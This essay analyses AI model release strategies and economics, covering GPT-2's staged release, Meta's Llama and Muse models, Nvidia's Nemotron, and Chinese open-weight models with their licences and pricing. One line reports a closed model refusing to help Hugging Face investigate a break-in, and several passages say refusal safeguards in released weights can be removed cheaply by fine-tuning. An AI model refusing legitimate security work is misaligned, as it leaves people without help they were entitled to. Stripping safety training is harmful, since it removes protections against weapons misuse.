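The Brown students' copy had been public for over two months by November, and OpenAI still knew of no serious abuse, which suggests that the last stage of the delay prevented little harm. The delay also produced few defences: a detector too weak to use alone, some useful studies and a template contract. But researchers went without the largest version for only nine months. OpenAI probably prevented little harm with GPT-2, and its decision is easier to defend as practice for later releases.

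The staged release of GPT-2 had mixed results as a rehearsal. Some laboratories copied the approach, but the Brown students did not, and a staged release only works while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. Shevlane interviewed 42 people in the field about this and later attempts to control how research spreads, and found some minor successes but slow progress overall. The Stanford report proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. Developers still use delays. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

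Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared forecasting AI risks to betting on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. He also warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

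The largest open models now have more than 600 times as many weights as GPT-2. According to Willison (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a model in January 2026 that beat GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests. The training took about three hours and cost $73 in rented computing, compared with about $43,000 for the original. GPT-2 continued whatever text it was given and had no training in following instructions, while current models can carry out long programming tasks and find security flaws. GPT-2's harmless record is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if a current model were published.

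### GPT-3 and the start of paid access

OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In June 2020 it opened an interface to approved users, and later that year it began charging for the text they processed. The company had set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft that July.

Paid access let OpenAI cut off a GPT-3 customer at any time, but it could not withdraw a version of GPT-2 after releasing it. If spammers had taken up the 774-million-parameter version in September, OpenAI could only have cancelled the next stage. Paid access gives this control only as long as the weights stay secret. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI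 Release*.

Keeping the weights private also protected OpenAI's revenue from the kind of competition that Redis and Elastic faced from Amazon. In 2019 OpenAI had neither lost nor gained sales by withholding GPT-2, apart from whatever the publicity was worth. After 2020 it had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold weights, and a company with no interest in safety would have made the same choice. That does not make the safety argument false, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge.

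OpenAI acknowledged both motives in its 2023 report on GPT-4, which cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for disclosing nothing about the model's size, hardware or training data. VentureBeat's *Lightning AI CEO slams OpenAI's GPT-4 paper as masquerading as research* describes the angry reaction. The commercial and safety motives overlap only partly, since a company that sells access loses revenue when caution leads it to admit customers slowly or delay new models.

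Researchers outside OpenAI could now send prompts to GPT-3 but not examine or alter its weights. In May 2022 Meta offered them OPT-175B, a model of the same size. *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) presented it as an open alternative to OpenAI's "closely guarded" model. Meta gave OPT-175B only to researchers who applied for it, but let anyone download the smaller versions.

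## Meta and Nvidia: giving away models to sell something else

After OPT-175B, Meta restricted access again with LLaMA, a new family of language models. In February 2023 it offered the weights to researchers who applied, but the weights leaked within about a week. Meta then published its models openly for about two years, kept the weights of its best model private, and began publishing weights again in 2026. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI models run on, also gives models away. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and Nvidia earns nearly all of its money from chips.

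### LLaMA and Llama 2

LLaMA came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta said it wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models. Meta was also behind commercially, since ChatGPT had been public for three months and Meta had nothing like it. Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3, which was 13 times larger, on most tests. The safety tests covered bias, toxic language and false statements, but not weapons or hacking.

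In early March someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect, and two US senators later wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how it had assessed the risks beforehand. Meanwhile, outsiders were improving the model at no cost to Meta, which could learn from their work. By the middle of March a programmer had it running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions.

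In July 2023 Meta let anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially, unless their products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Those companies needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. A start-up could build on Llama 2 and later pass 700 million users without asking, so the clause affected only a handful of companies, such as Google and Apple. Unlike MongoDB and Redis, which began with open-source licences, Meta included a restriction in its first commercial licence. A court filing unsealed in 2025 showed that Meta also took a share of revenue from some of the companies that hosted Llama.

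Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests and had more than 350 people try to get harmful answers out of it. Meta held back a 34-billion-weight version because it had not had time to test that version properly. But the refusals in the published versions were easy to remove. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, removed them from the 13-billion-weight version for less than $200.

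### Zuckerberg's business reasons

Zuckerberg explained the strategy in a public letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. One reason was that he did not want Meta to depend on another company's platform. Meta reaches most of its users through phones, so it has to follow Apple's rules, and it had estimated that a single change to Apple's privacy settings would cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue in 2022. If closed models became the next platform, their owners could set terms for Meta as Apple does.

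He also expected outsiders to lower Meta's costs. Meta had earlier published its server and data centre designs, and suppliers had adopted them as standards, which he said had saved the company billions. Finally, Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so, he said, releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". In Lerner and Tirole's terms, Meta gave up very little revenue by releasing Llama.

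The letter is less specific about what Meta would sell more of. Android phones come with Google's search engine, but a hospital that runs Llama on its own servers doesn't show its staff Meta ads. So most of the benefit to Meta had to come indirectly, through better and cheaper models for its own apps and less pricing power for its rivals.

Llama 3.1 was close to the best closed models of the time on many tests. To check whether it would help someone plan a chemical or biological attack, Meta gave pairs of volunteers six hours to write a plan, some with only the internet and others with the model as well. Meta found no significant difference between the two groups' plans, a result that concerns only the risk the model adds to what people can already do with the internet. Zuckerberg had said in an interview that April that he would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed so much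 that publishing it seemed irresponsible.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025. It advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. But Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked outside the top thirty. Many developers were disappointed with both models, and Meta postponed a third, much larger one.

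In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The next month Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. *Life After Llama* describes it as leading on some health and image tests but falling short in coding and in agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks that a model carries out with little supervision. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

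Meta cited safety as its reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated three weeks after the launch, gives this some support. It rates the model without safeguards as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Meta had not shown that Muse Spark could help someone build such a weapon, but the model did well enough on the tests that Meta could not rule out a material contribution. With safeguards, the rating fell to "moderate or lower", the level Meta's rules require for release.

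The lower rating applies to Muse Spark running inside Meta's own app. Meta's safeguards were refusals of dangerous requests, systems for detecting persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. Detection and monitoring work only on Meta's servers. Meta also tested refusals on the deployed system rather than the model alone, and the system refused 98.0% of a set of biological requests and 99.4% of chemical ones. Someone with the weights could have removed the refusals too, leaving a model close to the one Meta had rated as high risk.

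The same report contains evidence that publishing the weights would have added less risk than this rating suggests. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of high-risk steps towards a weapon, which it calls bottlenecks. Muse Spark scored 66.7 for chemical threats and 50.0 for biological ones. One open model scored 53.3 and 56.3, so people could already download something roughly as capable. The other two scored zero for chemical threats and less than 30 for biological ones.

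Meta also had commercial reasons to close the model. It had spent heavily on a new team and wanted to show that it could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. As with GPT-3, outsiders cannot tell how much the safety finding influenced the decision.

### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

On 5 August 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 and a coding tool, both closed. Five days later it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from Muse Spark, under the Apache 2.0 licence. A compressed version of Glimmer's language model fits in less than 20 gigabytes, so it can run on a good desktop computer. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which Meta published with the weights, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

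Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* the same day. It argues mainly that concentrated control of AI is dangerous, a claim that came up again in the dispute over Chinese models. It also calls for American open models to be the best in the world. By then, Chinese developers had taken a large share of the downloads that once went to Llama.

*Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), by the industry analyst Patience, gives a more commercial explanation. Meta was never going to earn much from selling access to a 30-billion-weight model, because Google, Alibaba and Mistral already offered free ones of about that size. When people run Glimmer on their own computers, Meta does not pay for the computing. Open weights may also get Meta's technology onto laptops, where an assistant can use files and calendars that Apple and Google often keep from other companies' phone apps. Zuckerberg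 made a similar complaint about platforms in 2024.

Patience also points out that Meta gets no requests or answers to train on when people run Glimmer privately, though building a better assistant requires examples of how assistants fail. Meta offers developers a discount on its paid interface if they let it train on this data. Rivals can also use Glimmer to help train their own models.

Meta can afford such costs, but less easily than in 2024. PPC Land reports that its advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in a single quarter. Patience reports that Meta planned to spend at least $130 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2026, and that the cash left over after such spending had fallen 91% in a year.

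### Whether Meta kept its promise on Muse Spark 1.2

News reports from August differ on what Meta promised. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported only that developers would get a way to access the model, which they already had through Meta's paid interface.

In his essay, Zuckerberg says only that Meta will resume releasing "some open source models soon" and does not name Muse Spark 1.2. Wang made the specific promise, announcing "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2". Patience noticed that "a version" left Meta room to publish something weaker than the original.

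Meta released the weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the version number, 1.2, only in the name of its illustration file. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from the project that maintains PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, states the version explicitly. Meta therefore kept its promise a little over nine weeks after making it.

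Meta gave the published model more safety training than the version it had been selling. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that this lowered the model's score by about one point on a widely used index of model ability. He places Muse Spark Open well ahead of other American open models but behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta advertises that it can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

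The licence is much stricter than Glimmer's. By Lambert's account, a company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta to build the model into its products. Those products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of forbidden uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on those outputs. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

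Meta's basis for judging the release safe is less clear. In April it had relied partly on monitoring to bring Muse Spark's risk down from "high", but in October it published the weights of a later version, which it cannot monitor. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had "strong safeguards" and met the thresholds for release, and promised a full evaluation report. Its framework had a new name by then, so the two assessments may not have used the same thresholds. Extra refusal training makes casual misuse harder, but fine-tuning can undo it. Meta could have argued that the marginal risk was small because people could already download more capable Chinese models, but it did not do so in the announcement.

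### Who approves a release

Zuckerberg wrote in August that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to release very powerful AI. Meta's independent board of directors would therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He urged other companies to do something similar.

This gives some protection against a hasty decision by one executive, and Patience calls it a meaningful concession. But the board is Meta's own and has a duty to its shareholders, unlike the neutral outside board that the Stanford report had proposed for deciding who gets early access. Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention the board, so readers cannot tell from it what the directors examined or whether they asked for changes.

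### Why Nvidia wants good free models

Nvidia's reasons for giving away models are easier to follow than Meta's. Its revenue was about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, mostly from chips for data centres. Anyone who downloads a large model needs chips to run it, so a capable free model can create customers for Nvidia.

Open models also influence whose chips people use. Google runs its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips from Google and Amazon. The companies that host open models mostly use Nvidia's. If a bank stops paying for Gemini and rents an open model from one of these hosts, Nvidia gains a sale even though the bank uses no more AI than before. Nvidia also benefits from having more customers, because large cloud companies have accounted for about half of its data-centre sales. That share gives them bargaining power, and several are designing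 chips to replace Nvidia's.

The strategy could backfire if free models become much more efficient. If a new model needs half as many chips for each answer, Nvidia sells more chips only when people ask for more than twice as many answers. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model in January 2025 that it said had been cheap to train, investors doubted that demand would grow that much, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Its revenue still grew by 65% over the following year, so demand for chips rose much faster than efficiency reduced it, though many other things also increased demand.

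### What Nvidia publishes with Nemotron

Nvidia calls its own open models Nemotron. It announced the third generation in December 2025 in three sizes, from about 30 billion to about 500 billion weights. Along with the weights, Nvidia promised to publish its training software, detailed recipes for using it, and all the training data it has the right to redistribute. It also shares simulated tasks that developers use to train models by trial and error.

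This is far more than Meta publishes with Llama or Muse, and it comes close to what the Open Source Initiative asks for. It also suits a chip company, because training a new model from published data and recipes takes many more chips than running or fine-tuning a finished one. Meta would gain little from others training models this way, and publishing its data and recipes would help its competitors.

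Nvidia designs the larger Nemotron models around a compact number format that its newest chips process especially quickly. People can run the weights on other hardware, but they may lose some of the speed. Nvidia also keeps CUDA closed. Programmers use this software to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, and it is one of the main reasons customers find it hard to switch suppliers.

The original licence for these models allowed commercial use, but it ended a user's rights if they disabled a safety guardrail without adding a similar one. Nvidia can enforce this term only through legal action, as with Meta's list of forbidden uses.

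### The Poolside deal and competition with customers

Nvidia has reportedly agreed to pay about $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, a start-up that trains models to write software, and to invest another $1 billion in the company. The licence gives Nvidia the right to use what Poolside has built, and the investment gives it a share of the company that it could sell later.

Six billion dollars is less than 3% of Nvidia's annual revenue, though it is a lot to pay for technology that may end up in free models. Nvidia keeps a little over 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of making its products, so it would need roughly $8 billion to $9 billion in extra sales, or about 4% of one year's revenue, to recover the money. Few other companies could justify the price this way, since a developer that sells only access to models would have to earn it back from the models.

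Nvidia risks hurting its own customers by giving models away. Intel could support Linux without much danger because Microsoft, which lost sales to Linux, was not one of the main buyers of Intel's chips. But the companies that sell access to AI models are also among the biggest users of Nvidia's chips. If free Nemotron models force OpenAI to cut its prices, OpenAI will have less money to spend on computing. Nvidia could also lose money on its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

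The risk has been small so far because Nemotron models have trailed the best closed ones and mostly compete for cheaper, simpler work. The risk would grow if Nvidia used Poolside's technology to compete in coding, one of the most profitable uses of closed models. Nvidia's customers might then put more money into their own chips or buy from AMD. They can't do much of this quickly, since they already buy as many advanced chips as they can get from several suppliers. Nvidia has faced this problem before. In 2025 it reportedly scaled back a cloud service that competed with the cloud companies buying its chips.

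### Do companies open their models only when they are behind?

Critics of Meta often claim that companies publish weights when they are behind and withhold them when they are ahead. Three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder, with closed weights. Lambert ranks the series behind only one Anthropic model on standard tests and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced models closed for reasons of security and performance.

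| Meta's release | Access | Position at the time | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Approved researchers only | Behind OpenAI | No |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Public weights | Well behind GPT-4 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Public weights | Close to the best closed models | Weakly |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Public weights | Behind | Yes |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Closed | Behind in coding and agentic work | No |
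| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Public weights | A small model, less capable than Muse Spark | Yes |
| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | Closed | Among the best few | Mostly |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Public weights | Behind the best Chinese open models | Yes |

The original Muse Spark is the clearest exception, because Meta was behind and still kept its model closed. LLaMA fits poorly too, though Meta was then following its earlier practice with OPT-175B and may not have had a commercial plan. Llama 3.1 is ambiguous, because Zuckerberg predicted in his 2024 letter that future Llama models would lead the industry, which suggests he then meant to publish even a leading model. Meta has never been clearly ahead, so nobody knows whether he would have done so.

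A better explanation is that Meta openly releases models it does not expect to sell. In 2024 it sold almost no access to models. By October 2026 it had a paid interface and a subscription coding tool, and *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) describes a push for subscription income beyond advertising. As this business grows, Meta can rely less on Zuckerberg's argument that publishing a model does not reduce the company's revenue. This explains why Meta kept Muse Spark closed if it already planned in April to sell the model, but the safety finding could also explain that decision.

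The same explanation works for Nvidia if we apply it to each product separately. Nvidia is behind in models and gives away Nemotron, but it is far ahead in chips and keeps CUDA, the software for programming them, closed.

Meta also seems to be using time to separate what it sells from what it gives away. It kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for 71 days, during which it launched a successor, Muse Spark 1.3, and then Muse Wonder. In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". HashiCorp's licence includes a similar but much longer delay. Meta has not committed to a schedule, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company declined to say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. If Meta also opens Muse Wonder after a delay, its directors will have to decide whether a much more capable model is safe to publish. Muse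 Wonder would still be just as useful to someone who wanted to misuse it, even if a successor had made it less valuable to Meta.

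## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot: open weights from Chinese companies

Three Chinese companies released strong open-weight models within three weeks in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI, a start-up founded in 2023, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. On 13 August the start-up DeepSeek launched the finished version of its V4-Pro, and Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba can fund free models from its other businesses, as Meta and Nvidia do. DeepSeek and Moonshot mainly sell access to the same models they give away, so any host with enough chips can compete with them.

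### Alibaba: free models and paid computing

Companies that download Alibaba's Qwen models need computers to run them on, which Alibaba rents out. Alibaba also sells ready-made access to models. These sales had reached an annual rate of 16 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion) by August 2026, according to the earnings call summary in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Most of the money came from Alibaba's own models, but other developers' models brought in a sizeable amount at a similar profit margin. So Alibaba loses little when a customer prefers a rival's open model, provided the customer runs it in Alibaba's cloud. DoNews' *AI 云半年进账 1094 亿之后* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 already runs on chips Alibaba designed, and Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot.

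Alibaba's accounts give a rough idea of the cost. Its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) lists an adjusted profit of 5.6 billion yuan for the cloud division and a loss of 13.9 billion for the division that trains the models and runs the Qwen apps. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (Rao, 2026) reports that in the next quarter the profit rose to 8.8 billion and the loss shrank to 10.5 billion. The AI labs and apps still lost more than the whole cloud division earned. But part of that loss comes from running a popular chatbot, and many cloud customers would presumably have rented computers even without Qwen.

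From September 2025, Alibaba kept each new flagship model closed and published only smaller ones, according to the newsletter AI Central. It ended that policy with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, but the free version handles only text and always reasons at length before it answers. Qwen's download page directs people who want image input, built-in tools or a longer default limit on text to Alibaba's paid service. MongoDB divides its free and paid databases in much the same way.

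Alibaba's cloud division increased its revenue by 53% in the quarter when the company released the weights. Growth had already been 45% in the quarter before, and the release came only halfway through that quarter, so these figures can't show whether opening the flagship model brought in customers.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot: selling what they give away

DeepSeek charges developers for each token its models process or generate. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence, so other companies can host it and sell access without paying DeepSeek. DeepSeek is private and does not publish accounts.

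Moonshot sells chatbot subscriptions, services for businesses and paid access for developers. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted few users. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Moonshot spent about $100 million on advertising in 2024. Moonshot then cut its advertising and published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025.

Moonshot's sales have grown quickly since. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after another open release, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that it reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. Annual recurring revenue is current sales projected over a year, so the June figure means roughly $25 million a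 month. All three figures come from unnamed people, some of whom were describing a company about to sell shares. The models also improved over this period, and they might have sold well even if they had been closed.

### How hosts compete on price

Suppose a host spends $1.20 on chips, electricity and staff to produce a million tokens with an open model. The model's developer has the same expenses but must also recover the cost of training. If that adds $1 for every million tokens it expects to sell, it needs to charge $2.20. The host can charge $1.50 and make a profit. A second host running the same weights can then offer $1.30, and customers have little reason to refuse. The price ends up slightly above $1.20, and the developer recovers almost none of its training costs from sales.

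In practice, hosts are not quite interchangeable, because they differ in speed, reliability and how they handle data. Some compress the weights to save memory, which can make the answers worse. The developer can also be the only seller for a while, as Moonshot was when it offered K3 only through its own platform for 11 days before publishing the weights. Moonshot also wrote a licence for K3 that makes undercutting harder. When chips are scarce, a host already at capacity gains nothing by cutting its price.

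### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

Under the K2 licence, large companies only had to display the model's name. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* adds a condition for companies that sell access to language models and give customers real control over the inputs. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months.

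The $20 million threshold applies to all of a host's revenue. A cloud company with $100 million in sales needs an agreement even if it expects to earn only $1 million from K3, while a host with $15 million in total sales does not. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology in China and the United States, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Companies owe nothing if they use K3 internally, only build it into a feature of their own product, or reach it through a host Moonshot has certified.

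The licence does not set a fee. In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. Moonshot had reportedly outlined similar terms to other large customers. If a host earned $30 million from K3 and paid Moonshot 30% of it, Moonshot would receive $9 million. If the host also spent $20 million on computing, it would have $1 million left.

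In the earlier example, a host that gives up 30% of its sales has to charge about $1.71 to cover its $1.20 in costs, and Moonshot receives the other 51 cents. Moonshot would also make 51 cents by selling the tokens itself at that price with the same costs, so it would matter much less who served the customer. MongoDB and Redis tried to get this income from cloud companies by changing their licences, but Moonshot included the condition when it first published K3, so nobody has an earlier version of K3 under looser terms.

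Collecting the money may be difficult because the fee depends on a count of tokens made by the host. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reports that the two sides had not agreed on auditing, the exact share, or whether Moonshot could see any customer data. Signed contracts would also give the US government something definite to prohibit if it decided to restrict Chinese models.

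Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max is similar. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* puts the threshold at $50 million, though early reports had predicted the same $20 million.

| Model | When a host needs a separate agreement | When a maker of coding or office assistants needs one | When a product must show the model's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Above $20 million in 12 months | Never, unless it also sells access to models | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
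| Qwen3.8-Max | Above $50 million in 12 months | Above $50 million in 12 months | Same as K3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a smaller model | At any revenue | At any revenue | Same as K3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a laptop | Never | Never | Never |

A start-up that earns $60 million a year from a coding assistant could build on K3 for free, but would need Alibaba's permission to use Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba sells such assistants itself, and Qwen's licence for Flash-Next names two of them, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples of the restricted category. Alibaba can refuse permission or charge for it, so the clause protects those products as well as its cloud business. Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight model under Apache 2.0, perhaps because people who run a model on a laptop were unlikely to become cloud customers.

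### DeepSeek's price rise

DeepSeek instead raised its prices. V4-Pro went on sale in April 2026 at a list price of $3.48 per million output tokens, with a temporary 75% discount. In May DeepSeek made the discount permanent, according to Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026), and competitors also cut their prices. In June it announced a surcharge for busy hours, according to Jiang's *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (2026). A much larger increase took effect on 16 August.

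| Price per million output tokens | V4-Pro | V4-Flash, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 August | $0.87 | $0.28 |
| Off-peak, from 16 August | $1.98 | $0.66 |
| Peak, from 16 August | $3.96 | $1.32 |

Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, so American customers pay the lower rate throughout their working day. Someone who used V4-Pro evenly around the clock would pay an average of about $2.56, three times the earlier price but a quarter less than the April list price.

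The steepest increase was for cached input, or text that the system has already processed for an earlier request. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reports that its price at peak times rose 1,100%, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens. This affects agents most, because they resend a task's history to the model at every step. A long coding job that reused 50 million cached tokens, read 500,000 new ones and wrote 200,000 would have cost about 4 yuan before the change and about 25 yuan at peak times afterwards.

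If hosts push prices towards cost, customers should have been able to escape the increase by moving to another host. DeepSeek may have been able to raise its prices anyway because it had been charging less than other hosts could. APIYI's *DeepSeek Moves to Peak/Off-Peak Billing* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek ran short of capacity, the alternatives from Alibaba and from ByteDance's cloud service cost more. APIYI resells access and was justifying its own price increase, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with price increases at other companies. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that Tencent's cloud business had raised its prices twice that year and the developer Zhipu three times.

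DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. Charging half price at quiet times fits that explanation, since it encourages customers to move work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. Competition still limits what DeepSeek can charge, but that limit can rise if other hosts have to pay more to get additional chips.

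### How many people use Chinese models

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads. Lü (2026), in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, notes that this put them ahead of American models for the first time. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same small file thousands of times, while a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people. The Hugging Face page for the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen model has shown only 978 downloads in a month, but few people own computers that could run it, and the count doesn't include those who use it through a host.

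Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to different models and hosts, are closer to actual use. In August 2026 eight of its ten most used models by volume of text were open, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. However, the figures cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter. A large company that has a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't need a marketplace, and developers who compare prices probably use one more than most. The figures also measure text rather than spending, which favours cheap models. DeepSeek took the lead 13 days before it raised its prices, when V4-Pro cost less than a quarter of the new peak price.

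In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products. The survey did not separate Chinese models from others.

The price gap between open and closed models depends heavily on which two models are compared. On 1 September, Mozilla put the best open model two points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely used index of ability, at 30% of the price. The same open model was three points behind the highest-scoring closed model, at 60% of its price. These are list prices per token, and large customers may get discounts. A model that costs a quarter as much per token costs half as much per task if it needs twice as many tokens.

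Such comparisons go out of date quickly. On 13 August Lü compared V4-Pro at $0.87 with Grok 4.6, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, at $6. Three days later V4-Pro cost $3.96 at peak times, so its price had risen from about a seventh of Grok's to about two-thirds. It was still far cheaper than Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune (2026).

### Why the companies publish their weights

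Publicity is the best-supported motive for releasing open weights, at least for Moonshot. The company did better after it gave its models away than it had with a closed model and a large advertising budget. Interconnected reports that Moonshot made the change because the first Kimi was poorly received, and that hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company before developers began using its open models.

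Many foreign companies don't want to send private data to servers run by a Chinese firm. Open weights let them use a Chinese model on other servers. American hosts such as Fireworks AI and Together AI run Moonshot's Kimi models on their own computers, under their own data rules. Moonshot could have licensed K3 privately to such hosts and kept the weights secret, as Anthropic does when it sells Claude through Amazon and Google. But a customer that doesn't trust any host needs the weights so it can run the model itself. Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines while investigating a break-in, after a closed American model refused to help, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

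Moonshot is clearly short of chips. It had to pause new sign-ups after launching K3, and earlier in the year some business customers had offered tens of millions of dollars in commitments and prepayments to secure capacity. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Publishing the weights lets foreign hosts serve customers with chips that Moonshot could not get. The shortage explains why Moonshot needs outside hosts, but it is a weaker explanation for letting anyone download K3, because Moonshot could license the model privately to the same hosts.

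There is less evidence about recruiting. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that publishing gives a company a cultural appeal. This makes recruiting a stated motive, but it does not show that anyone joined DeepSeek because it publishes its work. A well-known open model also makes its creators better known to other employers and investors. Lin Junyang, who led Qwen, has left Alibaba and started his own company with money from Tencent.

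China's government also favours open models. A national AI plan published in August 2025 called for support for open-source projects, and the policy may make publishing models more attractive through funding or goodwill. But it evidently left companies free to keep their models closed. Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, began keeping its flagships closed in September and continued for almost a year.

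### Whether sales pay for training

Moonshot's sales probably do not yet cover the cost of developing its models. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $2 billion in May 2026, several times its annual recurring revenue, and wants to raise another $3 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong. Some of that money may be for chips and expansion. For licence fees to equal June's recurring revenue of $300 million, hosts would have to sell $1 billion of K3 a year and pay Moonshot the full 30%. US officials have accused Moonshot of saving on training by distilling an American model, which it denies.

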